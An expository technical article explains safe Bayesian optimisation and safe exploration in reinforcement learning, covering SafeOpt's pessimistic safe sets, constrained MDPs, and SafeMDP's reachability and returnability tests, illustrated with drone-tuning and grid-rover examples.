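# Safe sets from Bayesian optimisation in deep reinforcement learning: pessimistic estimates and the propagation of safety across states

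## The problem of learning by trial when failures are not allowed

Safe exploration is the study of how a system can learn by trial when some trials would do damage. Safe Bayesian optimisation is a well-established approach to it. An engineer supplies a few settings known to be harmless, and the algorithm tries a new one only when a cautious estimate from the results so far indicates that it meets a safety threshold. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to extend this idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent moves from one situation to the next and learns from rewards, and in particular to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks make the estimates.

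Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a small commercial drone this way. Its controller had two gains, one for how strongly the drone reacts to being in the wrong place and one for how strongly it reacts to its own speed. In each five-second experiment the drone had to move one metre, and it received a score that fell with tracking error and control effort. Some of the 10,000 pairs of gains in the grid were certain to crash it. With the starting pair, the drone flew stably but badly. The safety threshold had to be slightly below that pair's score, because otherwise no neighbouring pair could have qualified as safe. After 30 experiments the algorithm had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no experiment had scored below the threshold.

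Ordinary Bayesian optimisation chooses informative experiments regardless of whether they are safe. It would have started with the gains (0.1, 0.1), where its model was most uncertain, and those gains make the drone unstable. The drone avoided this because it ran a modified version of SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

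*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) tuned two controller parameters of a simulated Franka robot arm for 200 iterations, from a single safe starting point, without a safety violation, even though the best rewards lay close to the safety limit. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes how engineers safely tuned the gait and feedback parameters of a real legged robot. It also notes that Bayesian optimisation can handle only a small number of variables. A neural network that controls a robot has thousands or millions of parameters.

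### Why ordinary reinforcement learning does not serve

In reinforcement learning, a *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment. The drone's state would be its position, velocity, pitch and rate of rotation. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as commanding a new pitch angle, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a number called a *reward* and moves to a new state. If the new state depends only on the current state and action (plus chance), the setup is a Markov decision process.

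The agent wants a lot of reward in the long run, not only at the next step. The *value function* of a policy $\pi$ measures this. It is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$V_r^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big], \qquad \text{where } s_0 = s$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

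In this setup, the agent learns that falling over is bad only by falling over, usually many times. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) write in *SafeExplorer* that "learning requires failures, and on real hardware every failure has a price."

Several methods reduce the number of failures during training or the damage they do. Most robotics groups train in simulation, where a robot can fall hundreds of thousands of times without damage, but a policy trained there is only as good as the simulator. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, instead built a sturdier robot, a four-legged machine that withstands the wear of random exploration and is easy to repair with 3D-printed parts. It learns to walk from scratch in about an hour. This approach works for a 1.2 kg research robot but not for a car. Daneshmand and colleagues gave the learner a separate recovery controller that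 takes over whenever the robot leaves a region the designer has marked as safe. In simulation, this cut training falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three walking tasks, compared with a standard algorithm. Some falls remained, and the method depends on a recovery controller that works. On the task with the factor of 43, 8.7% of the interventions ended in a fall.

### Costs and budgets

Reward alone also conveys little about harm. In an experiment from *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated robot had to place a plate on a counter and was rewarded for bringing it closer to its target. The robot learned to drop the plate, since that closed the distance fastest. Subtracting a penalty for damage from the reward produced gentler placements. But the designer must then choose how heavily to weigh damage against progress (the experimenters used a weight of 2 for this task), and with a badly chosen weight,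 breaking the plate can still yield more total reward. The robot also learns nothing from the penalty until something has been damaged.

The usual alternative is to keep harm in a separate account. A *constrained Markov decision process* has a second number at each step, the *cost* $c(s,a)$, and a *budget* $d$. The agent maximises reward subject to a limit on expected discounted cost:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

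Here $J_r$ is the expected discounted reward, and both expectations also average over an episode's possible starting states. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which may use energy at any rate on the way to a charger as long as the total stays below what the battery holds.

The formula is more permissive than it looks. First, it constrains an average, so a policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 50 in the remaining one has an expected cost of 0.5 and satisfies a budget of 1. Second, discounting gives little weight to harm that occurs late. If a crash has a cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 has an expected discounted cost of about 0.007, which is within a budget of 0.01. Some formulations, such as the one in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and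 colleagues, 2026), avoid the discounting problem by adding up undiscounted costs over an episode of fixed length, but they still constrain an average.

### What an estimate has to supply

To approve a setting before trying it, an algorithm needs a prediction and an estimate of how wrong that prediction could be. A *Gaussian process*, a probability model over functions, provides both. After a few measurements, it gives a mean $\mu(x)$ (the best guess) and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ (the uncertainty) for every input $x$. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. The mean and standard deviation define an interval, $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious the algorithm is.

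Suppose a setting is safe if its score is at least 0, and $\beta = 2$. A setting with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 has an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, so the algorithm may try it. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the interval would start at −0.1, and the algorithm must not try the setting yet.

None of this works without assumptions about the unknown function, because otherwise it could drop sharply between two measurements. The simpler assumption is a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which limits how fast the function can change: $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$, where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two inputs. If $L = 2$ and the score at some point is at least 0.6, then every point within a distance of 0.3 has a score of at least 0.

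The *RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) norm bound* $B$ limits how irregular the unknown function can be, as measured by the kernel of the Gaussian process. The kernel $k(x,x')$ describes how closely the values at two inputs should go together. Adding up copies of the kernel centred on different points $x_i$, each with its own weight $\alpha_i$, gives a function whose squared norm is $\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. The norm is small for a gentle function and large for one that swings steeply between neighbouring points, because the steep function needs large weights of opposite sign.

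The norm bound is what turns the standard deviation from a degree of belief into a guarantee. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) sets out the link for measurements without noise: $\sigma(x)$ equals the worst prediction error at $x$ over all functions of norm 1. If the true function has norm at most $B$, the error is therefore at most $B\sigma(x)$. Noise adds a second term. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the most commonly used version for round $t$:

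$$\beta_t = \|f\|_k + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

In this formula, $\|f\|_k$ is the norm (in practice one uses the bound $B$), $R$ describes the size of the noise, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. The term $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ measurements could yield about the function and is unrelated to discounting.

The interval has to hold at all inputs and in all rounds at once, which is a much stronger requirement than that of the usual 95% interval. If each of the drone's 10,000 settings had its own interval with a 5% chance of missing the true value, about 500 of the intervals would be wrong at any given moment, and the algorithm might well pick one of those settings. The formula above meets the stronger requirement by making the intervals wider. In the drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta = 2$ instead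 of using the formula. Fiedler and colleagues report that every SafeOpt-type implementation they knew of before their own relied on a heuristic like this, which forfeits the formal guarantee. The thirty flights without a violation are good evidence about that drone, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

A neural network handles far larger problems but offers much less assurance. It might predict the next state or, as a *safety critic*, predict future cost directly. Either way, a standard network returns a single number with no interval around it. The common remedy is to train several networks, called an *ensemble*, on the same task and use their disagreement in place of $\sigma$. Vignola and colleagues ran an ensemble on a remote-controlled race car with 45 numbers in each observation and 60 decisions per second. A comparison run that applied the constraint only to the ensemble's average prediction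 incurred higher costs during training, so the disagreement carries useful information. Their safety theorem, however, covers the Gaussian process version of the algorithm. Theory for networks usually assumes a *calibrated model*, whose error bounds contain the truth everywhere with the stated probability. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) makes that assumption, but whether a trained network satisfies it must be tested empirically.

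Whether a pessimistic estimate is a high or a low one depends on the quantity being estimated. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) contrasts a drug dose, which is dangerous above a limit, with a drone's performance, which is dangerous below one. A *safety margin* is safe when it is high (at or above zero, unless stated otherwise), so its pessimistic bound is the lower end of the interval. A cost is safe when it is low, so its pessimistic bound is the upper end. Algorithms use the opposite end, the optimistic bound, to decide where exploring might be useful, but never to decide what is safe.

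### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength. The weakest covers only the final policy, so the agent must respect its budget after training but may exceed it during training. Many well-known methods aim for this, and it is adequate if training takes place in a simulator. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) tabulates algorithms by whether their guarantees cover training, convergence or both. Among the listed methods that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget, only DOPE has a guarantee that covers training.

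A stronger guarantee is safety on average during training. Every policy $\pi_n$ that the agent runs, from the first episode to the last, must satisfy $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$. Vignola and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves this with high probability over the whole of training. The high probability applies to each policy's *expected* cost being within budget, so an individual episode can still exceed the budget.

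How much that matters depends on how the cost is defined. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, show that one can choose the cost so that its expected total equals the probability of entering an unsafe state. A budget of 0.01 then allows a 1% chance of failure per episode. An agent that used its full budget in each of 1,000 independent episodes would fail about ten times while still satisfying the constraint.

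Safe Bayesian optimisation offers the strictest guarantee, which is safety at every step of training with high probability. Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting the algorithm tries has a true score at or above the threshold. The $\delta$ covers the entire run, so the allowed probability of any failure is the same for 1,000 trials as for ten. The theorem assumes a safe starting point, a known Lipschitz constant, a known norm bound and bounded noise. Some prior knowledge seems unavoidable, because without it there are no grounds for calling even the first action safe.

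But a "step" in that theorem is a complete trial. For the drone it was a five-second flight, summarised by one score, after which the experimenters could set up the next flight with any gains they liked. Sui and colleagues state that they consider only problems where decisions cause no state transitions, and that this restriction makes their algorithm simple and its guarantee strong. A reinforcement learning agent, however, has to travel to the states it needs to learn about, and a state that is harmless in itself may lead only to harmful ones. How must the algorithm and its guarantee change when the algorithm has to certify states that the agent reaches by moving, rather than single settings, and when the model behind the certificate is a neural network?

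## The safe set in Bayesian optimisation

SafeOpt works with a finite list of settings $x$, each with an unknown score $f(x)$, and a safety threshold $h$. It starts from the safe seed $S_0$. In each round, it updates its intervals, works out which settings it can certify as safe, and tries one of them, which gives a noisy measurement of the score. Safety comes from the intervals and the certification rule. The choice among certified settings affects only how quickly the safe set grows and how good a setting the algorithm eventually finds.

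### How the safe set grows

In round $t$, the Gaussian process gives each setting the interval $Q_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. SafeOpt does not use this interval on its own. It keeps the overlap of all the intervals so far:

$$C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap Q_t(x)$$

At the start, $C_0(x)$ is $[h, \infty)$ for a setting in the seed and the whole real line for any other setting. The interval $C_t(x)$ runs from the pessimistic bound $l_t(x)$ to the optimistic bound $u_t(x)$.

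The bounds come from the overlap of the intervals because a new interval can be worse than an old one. A low measurement pulls down the mean at neighbouring settings, and $\beta_t$ grows from round to round, so a setting that passed the test in round 10 might fail it in round 11. With the overlap, $l_t(x)$ can only rise and $u_t(x)$ can only fall. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) also uses the overlap so that a safe set based on these bounds cannot shrink. Taking the overlap doesn't reduce the probability that the bounds hold, since if every interval contains the true score, so does their overlap. But if one interval is wrong and puts the lower bound too high, no later measurement can bring it back down.

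The certification rule starts from a setting $x$ that is already in the safe set. It takes the worst score that $x$ could have, subtracts the most that the function could fall between $x$ and a new setting $x'$, and certifies $x'$ if the result is still at or above the threshold:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \left\{ x' : l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \right\}$$

Suppose the settings lie on a line, the threshold is 0 and $L = 2$. The algorithm has certified $x = 1$, where the score is between 0.6 and 1.4. A lower bound of 0.6 covers a distance of 0.3, so the rule certifies everything from 0.7 to 1.3. The lower bound at $x = 1.3$ is then 0, which is enough to permit a trial there but not to certify anything further out. If trials at 1.3 raise this bound to 0.5, the safe set extends another 0.25, to 1.55.

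The steps get shorter as the scores approach the threshold. If the lower bound at 1.55 only reaches 0.1, the next step is 0.05.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* certifies settings without a separate Lipschitz constant $L$ by measuring distance with the kernel, $d_k(x,x') = \sqrt{k(x,x) - 2k(x,x') + k(x',x')}$. A function whose RKHS norm is at most $B$ cannot change by more than $B\,d_k(x,x')$ between two settings, so the norm bound replaces $L$. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) instead bases safety only on a known Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise, which engineers can often justify more easily than a norm bound.

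The simplest option is to certify a new setting $x'$ if its own lower bound satisfies $l_t(x') \ge h$. The drone used this version. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) proved in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that it is as safe as the original rule, but they could not easily prove that it eventually finds everything the algorithm could safely find.

### Where to measure next

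SafeOpt only spends trials on settings that might turn out useful, and there are two ways to be useful. A *potential maximiser* is a certified setting that could still be the best one in the safe set, because its optimistic bound is at least as high as every certified setting's pessimistic bound. An *expander* is a certified setting whose measurement might allow the algorithm to certify something new. Formally, $x$ is an expander if some $x'$ outside the safe set satisfies

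$$u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

In the example, the upper bound at $x = 1$ was 1.4. If the true score were that high, every point within 0.7 of $x = 1$, from 0.3 to 1.7, would be safe. The safe set at that stage ran only from 0.7 to 1.3, so $x = 1$ was an expander. This makes $x = 1$ worth measuring again, but it doesn't permit a trial at 1.7.

The algorithm picks the setting with the widest interval, $u_t(x) - l_t(x)$, among the potential maximisers and expanders. It can stop once this largest width is below some accuracy $\varepsilon$, and then recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound. On the drone, this produced a few trials very close to the starting gains, then widely spaced trials that pushed the boundary outwards, and finally a cluster around the best gains.

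The version without a Lipschitz constant needs another test for expanders. Berkenkamp and colleagues pretended that a trial at $x$ had returned $u_t(x)$, added that measurement to the data and counted how many new settings would be certified. Doing this for every certified setting is slow. But the algorithm only selects the setting with the widest interval, so it can check only settings whose intervals are wider than that of the most uncertain potential maximiser, and stop at the first expander.

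*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still uses the safe seed, the safe set, the potential maximisers and the expanders, but it computes its uncertainty bounds differently.

### The theorem, and what "reachable" means

SafeOpt cannot promise to find the best safe setting. Noisy measurements pin down a score only to within some accuracy $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm may measure only where it has already certified safety. Sui and colleagues therefore asked what an ideal algorithm could certify if it knew the true scores inside a set $S$ to within $\varepsilon$:

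$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \left\{ x' : f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x \in S \right\}$$

Applying this operation to the seed repeatedly, until it adds nothing more, gives the reachable set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The benchmark for SafeOpt is the best score in that set, $f^*_\varepsilon$.

The theorem also guarantees convergence, under the same assumptions as the safety guarantee in the previous section. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and, from some round $t^*$ onwards, the algorithm's recommended setting scores at least $f^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon$.

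The safety half has a short proof. Assume that all the intervals are right, which is true with probability at least $1-\delta$. The seed is safe by assumption. Now take any setting $x'$ that the rule certifies in a later round. It got in through some $x$ with $l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, and therefore

$$f(x') \;\ge\; f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; h$$

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second holds because the interval at $x$ contains the true value, and the third is the certification rule. So $x'$ is also safe, and by induction every setting the algorithm certifies is safe. The intervals are the only source of chance in this argument, so $\delta$ applies to the whole run.

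A similar induction shows that the set never shrinks. A seed setting always certifies itself, because its distance to itself is zero and its lower bound never drops below $h$. If $x$ certified $x'$ in one round, then $x$ is still in the set in the next round by the induction hypothesis, and its lower bound is no lower, so it certifies $x'$ again.

The convergence half depends on the expanders. Suppose an ideal algorithm could certify some $x'$ from a certified $x$, but $x'$ is still outside the safe set. Then $f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. The upper bound at $x$ is at least $f(x)$, so $x$ is an expander. While the safe set stays the same, the algorithm keeps measuring the most uncertain expanders and potential maximisers. After finitely many rounds, all their intervals are narrower than $\varepsilon$. The lower bound at $x$ is then at least $f(x) - \varepsilon$, so the rule certifies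 $x'$. The set can therefore stop growing only when it contains $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The best setting in the safe set is always a potential maximiser, so the algorithm also estimates its score to within $\varepsilon$.

Sui and colleagues give a formula for how long this takes. With $\beta$ as the multiplier of the standard deviation, $t^*$ is the smallest whole number for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^{-2})}\cdot\frac{|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

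Here $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of settings that the algorithm could reach with perfect measurements. If there are 1,000 of them, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 173,000, and $t^*$ is larger by a factor of $\beta^2\gamma$. By comparison, the drone needed 30 trials. The formula is pessimistic partly because it covers the case where the safe set grows by one setting at a time. It proves that the search ends, but it is too loose to use for planning an experiment.

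The restriction to reachable settings matters more in practice. In the example with $L = 2$, suppose the settings are 0.1 apart and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A setting then needs a true score of at least 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to certify its neighbour. A run of settings that all score 0.2 would stop the expansion, even though they are all safe. A larger Lipschitz constant makes this worse, so an engineer who overstates $L$ to be careful ends up with a smaller reachable set. If an unsafe gap separates the best settings from the seed, the rule cannot cross it (GoSafe, described in a later section, addresses this case).

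### Separate constraints, and a crash

The original SafeOpt uses one score to measure both how good a setting is and whether it is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two in SafeOpt-MC, which maximises a performance score $f$ subject to any number of constraints $g_i(x) \ge 0$, each with its own intervals. The rule certifies a setting only if it passes every constraint, but different constraints can be certified from different safe settings, such as $x = 1$ for one and $x = 1.2$ for another. Each trial measures all the functions at once. The next trial tests the potential maximiser or expander with the widest interval on any function, so functions with very different units need rescaling first. The theorem still holds, with nearly the same proof.

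Their drone experiments show why the separation matters. The score in the first study included the drone's velocity, pitch and rotation as well as its position, so an unstable flight scored badly and a threshold on the score worked as a safety constraint. They then tuned a more sophisticated controller, scored it only by its average tracking error over a one-metre move, and again defined safety as a minimum score. Settings that made the drone respond faster had lower tracking error, so the algorithm treated them as safe and tried increasingly aggressive ones. These amplified the noise in the position measurements, and they stopped the experiment after the first serious crash.

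They then added a constraint that the drone must never rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second, since rapid rotation is a sign that it is oscillating around its target. This limit left little room, because the one-metre move is difficult to fly at less than 0.4. With this constraint the algorithm stayed within its limits and found that heavier damping allowed a slightly faster response without the oscillation. The theorem's guarantee covers only the quantity that the engineer specifies, and tracking error was the wrong one.

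In another experiment, the experimenters tested how fast the drone could fly in a circle with a radius of one metre. They treated speed as a *context*, a variable that affects which settings are safe but that the algorithm does not choose. Their kernel treated two flights as similar if both the settings and the speeds were similar, so the algorithm could also use data from slow flights to make predictions about faster ones. They always used the highest speed for which the algorithm had at least one certified setting, and raised the speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second without a violation.

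The guarantee for contexts also assumes that the algorithm already has a certified setting for any context that comes up. This is easy to ensure with flight speed, because the experimenters decide when to speed up. Like a context, the state of a reinforcement learning agent affects which actions are safe, but it depends partly on the agent's own last action. The agent must therefore be kept from moving into any state for which it has no certified action.

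### Why seeking reward alone can stall

Trials on expanders are useful because the search can get stuck if it only tries whichever certified setting looks most rewarding and lets the safe set grow as a by-product. That approach is equally safe, since it uses the same certification rule.

Suppose that on the line with $L = 2$ the algorithm has bounded the score at $x = 0.9$ between 1.1 and 1.3. The safe set ends at $x = 1.55$, where the score is between 0 and 0.8. An algorithm that only maximises reward would not measure at 1.55, because even the optimistic value there is below the score at 0.9. The boundary therefore stays where it is, and if the function rises to 2 at $x = 2.5$, the algorithm never measures there. SafeOpt measures at 1.55 because that setting is an expander.

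Sui and colleagues tested such a reward-seeking variant, which they called Safe-UCB, on 100 random functions with 100 seeds for each. SafeOpt got closer to the best reachable score on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes failed to expand past boundary settings that scored just above the threshold. The two methods had almost the same average scores on recorded data, which consisted of film ratings and the muscle responses of injured rats to spinal stimulation. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation was less safe on both datasets. Its fourth recommendation to one user, who had liked *Return of the Jedi*, was below the threshold.

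Reward-seeking seems to stall more when reward and safety are less closely related. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) compared methods on 50 random problems in which one function served as both reward and constraint. A purely reward-seeking method did about as well as SafeOpt, because the edge of the safe set often looked rewarding too. When they drew the reward and the constraint independently, the same method did very poorly. Robot problems are usually closer to the independent case, as the drone's tracking error and rotation speed showed.

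A safe optimisation algorithm can also explore more than it needs to. StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, first expands the safe set as far as it can and only then searches for reward. This suits a clinical trial in which patients are first asked only whether a stimulus is comfortable. In tests with spinal cord patients, StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found better stimulation. But Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, object that both SafeOpt and StageOpt learn about the entire boundary of the safe set, even when the best setting is already inside it. Their algorithm, GoOSE, takes a setting proposed by an ordinary reward-seeking method and explores only as far as necessary to find out whether that setting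 is safe.

### Choosing trials by information

The method of Bottero and colleagues, ISE-BO, has no explicit set of expanders and no Lipschitz constant. It certifies a setting if the setting's own lower bound is at or above the threshold, and prevents the safe set from shrinking by simply keeping everything that it has ever certified:

$$S_n = \{x : \mu_n(x) - \beta_n\sigma_n(x) \ge 0\} \cup S_{n-1}$$

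To choose a trial, ISE-BO considers pairs of settings: a certified setting $x$ that it could measure, and any other setting $z$ whose safety is in doubt. The uncertainty about whether $z$ is safe is an entropy. It is one bit if the odds are even and close to zero if the answer is nearly certain. Bottero and colleagues approximate it by

$$\hat H_n(z) = \ln 2 \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\pi \ln 2}\left(\frac{\mu_n(z)}{\sigma_n(z)}\right)^2\right)$$

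(in natural units, where one bit is $\ln 2$). If the mean at $z$ is exactly on the threshold, the uncertainty is one bit. If the mean is two standard deviations above or below the threshold, it is about 0.16 bits. With this approximation, one can calculate exactly how much a measurement at $x$ would reduce the uncertainty at $z$ on average. The value of $x$ for exploration is the largest such reduction over all $z$.

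A second quantity measures how much a trial at $x$ would reveal about the best safe reward. Both quantities are amounts of information, so the algorithm can compare them directly, and it tries the certified setting for which the larger of the two is highest. SafeOpt classifies each setting as an expander or not, then ranks the expanders only by the width of their intervals. ISE-BO instead estimates how much a measurement would help to settle a specific question about safety.

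On the 50 random problems the two methods did about equally well. ISE-BO did better on a function that stays barely above the threshold for a long stretch before rising to its best value. SafeOpt got past this stretch quickly only if its Lipschitz constant was neither too high nor too low. ISE-BO also did better on problems in four and six dimensions where measurements were noisier in one half of the space than in the other. SafeOpt ignores the noise level when choosing trials, so it measured both halves about equally often. Violations were similarly rare for both methods, as expected, since both used the same certification rule. Unrestricted optimisation broke the constraint several hundred times as often.

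Without the expander set, the algorithm must search over $x$ and $z$ together, which doubles the number of dimensions, and its comparison of the two kinds of information works best if reward and constraint have similar scales. The convergence proof still assumes a finite list of settings. It also defines the reachable settings differently, as those that are certifiably safe under every Gaussian process with correct intervals once its uncertainty inside the safe set is below $\varepsilon$. The safety guarantee still depends on the norm bound.

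### The safety argument in five premises

These algorithms choose trials differently but share one argument for safety. If the following five premises hold, no trial does harm, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first three are explicit in the proof. The other two are part of the problem that SafeOpt addresses, and an engineer tuning a controller would hardly notice them. Premises 4 and 5 fail for a moving agent, even if its model is a perfect Gaussian process. Using a neural network as the model puts premises 2 and 3 in doubt, whether or not the agent moves.

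1. A safe seed exists. A moving agent needs more than a harmless first state, because it also has to know how to behave safely from there.

2. The unknown function is regular, and the engineer knows the constant that says how regular. With a neural network there is usually no kernel in which to state a norm bound.

3. The bounds hold at all points and in all rounds at once. The disagreement between networks in an ensemble comes with no such guarantee.

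4. The algorithm can try any certified point directly. Turchetta and colleagues describe this as a graph with a link between every two points, whereas a moving agent has to pass through the states in between.

5. Each trial measures safety at once, and the result does not depend on what follows. For a moving agent, the safety of a state also depends on where it leads.

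## Safe states need a way in and a way back

The fourth premise, that the algorithm can try any certified point directly, fails in two ways for a rover on Mars. Cliffs may surround a flat patch of ground, leaving the rover no safe route to it. Or the rover may be able to reach a patch but not get out again.

A steep crater with a flat floor is an example of the second problem. Suppose the rover can roll down any slope but may damage itself if it tries to climb one steeper than 30°. SafeOpt's certification rule considers only safety margins, and these are all satisfied because the descent involves no climbing and the floor is flat. The rule would therefore allow the rover to enter. The rover would then stay on the crater floor permanently, undamaged but unable to learn about the rest of the terrain.

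In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) compare entering a state with no way back to skiing into a valley that has no lift. They point out that the guarantees of most exploration algorithms assume *ergodicity*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. A robot that can break or get stuck violates this assumption.

The remedy is to require *returnability*, which means the agent may enter a state only if it has a path back to the safe set through safe states. This is stricter than avoiding damage. A rover that can stand still on a crater floor is in no danger there, but returnability keeps it out because it could not climb back out. For a machine that cannot stand still, the requirement also rules out states that are safe now but from which it cannot avoid reaching an unsafe state later.

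### The three operators of SafeMDP

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to agents that move. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, works on a finite set of states. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a state $T(s,a)$ that is known in advance. The safety margin $g(s)$ is unknown, and it must be at least $h$ in every state the agent visits.

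Given a set $S$ of states known to be safe, a new state $s$ must pass three tests. The first is SafeOpt's regularity test. If the agent knows the margins inside $S$ to within $\varepsilon$, some $s' \in S$ must satisfy $g(s') - \varepsilon - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$. The states that pass this test, together with $S$ itself, form $R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S)$.

The second test is whether the agent can get there from $S$ in one step:

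$$R^{\text{reach}}(S) = S \cup \{s : s = T(s',a) \text{ for some } s' \in S \text{ and some action } a\}$$

The third is whether it can get back. For this test we need two sets, the set $\bar S$ that the agent has to return to and the set $S$ that it may travel through. The states that can return in one step are

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S,\bar S) = \bar S \cup \{s \in S : T(s,a) \in \bar S \text{ for some action } a\}$$

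Longer ways back come from applying this operator repeatedly. Any state in $S$ from which one action leads to a state that can return in one step can itself return in two, and so on:

$$R^{\text{ret}}_n(S,\bar S) = R^{\text{ret}}\big(S,\,R^{\text{ret}}_{n-1}(S,\bar S)\big)$$

With finitely many states, this process eventually stops adding new ones. The resulting set, $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S,\bar S)$, contains every state with a path of any length back to $\bar S$ that stays inside $S$.

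The agent may enter only states that pass all three tests:

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S) \,\cap\, R^{\text{reach}}(S) \,\cap\, \bar R^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S),\,S\big)$$

Repeating this whole operation from the safe seed $S_0$ until it adds no new states gives $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$, the largest region any algorithm could certify at that accuracy.

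The true margins are unknown, so SafeMDP uses the pessimistic bound $l_t$ instead. It keeps two sets. $S_t$ contains the states that pass the regularity test, and $\hat S_t$, the actual safe set, contains those that pass all three:

$$\hat S_t = S_t \,\cap\, R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1}) \,\cap\, \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})$$

The way back may lead through states in $S_t$ that the agent has never visited, as long as their bounds are good enough.

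### A small grid with a trap

The following example gives the safety margins of nine cells. The threshold is 0 and $L = 1$ per cell, where distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | A: 2 | B: 2 | C: 1 |
| **Middle** | D: 1 | E: 1 (trap) | F: 0 |
| **Bottom** | G: 1 | H: 0 | I: −1 |

The rover can move between neighbouring cells in both directions, except that it cannot leave E. Cell E is a small crater, and its margin of 1 is perfectly good. Cell I is unsafe. The rover starts in A, and to keep the arithmetic simple, its measurements are exact and it measures every cell in the safe set before the next round. (SafeMDP really takes one noisy measurement per round.)

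| Round | Measured so far | Pass the regularity test | Not yet one step away | No way back | Safe set after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B, C, D, E, G | C, E, G | E | A, B, D |
| 2 | A, B, D | all but I | F, H | E | A, B, C, D, G |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, G | all but I | none | E | A, B, C, D, F, G, H |

In round 1, the margin of 2 at A certifies everything within two moves. That includes C and G, but the rover cannot reach them in one step, so it leaves them for a later round. In round 2, E passes the regularity test and is one step from B, but it fails the return test, so the rover stays out. After round 3, the rover measures margins of 0 at F and H. These certify no further cells, so the search ends with seven.

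Suppose E had a one-way exit to H. The rover still couldn't go back the way it came, but it could go from E to H, then to G, then to D. In round 2, G and H both pass the regularity test and D is in the safe set. E would therefore join the safe set in round 2, even though the rover would not yet have visited G or H.

### The theorem

Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP measures at the expander with the widest interval, but it has to travel there and takes the shortest safe path. The trip can be long, so the agent usually makes many more moves than measurements.

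Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent passes through has a margin of at least $h$, and that after finitely many measurements

$$\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat S_t \subseteq \bar R_0(S_0)$$

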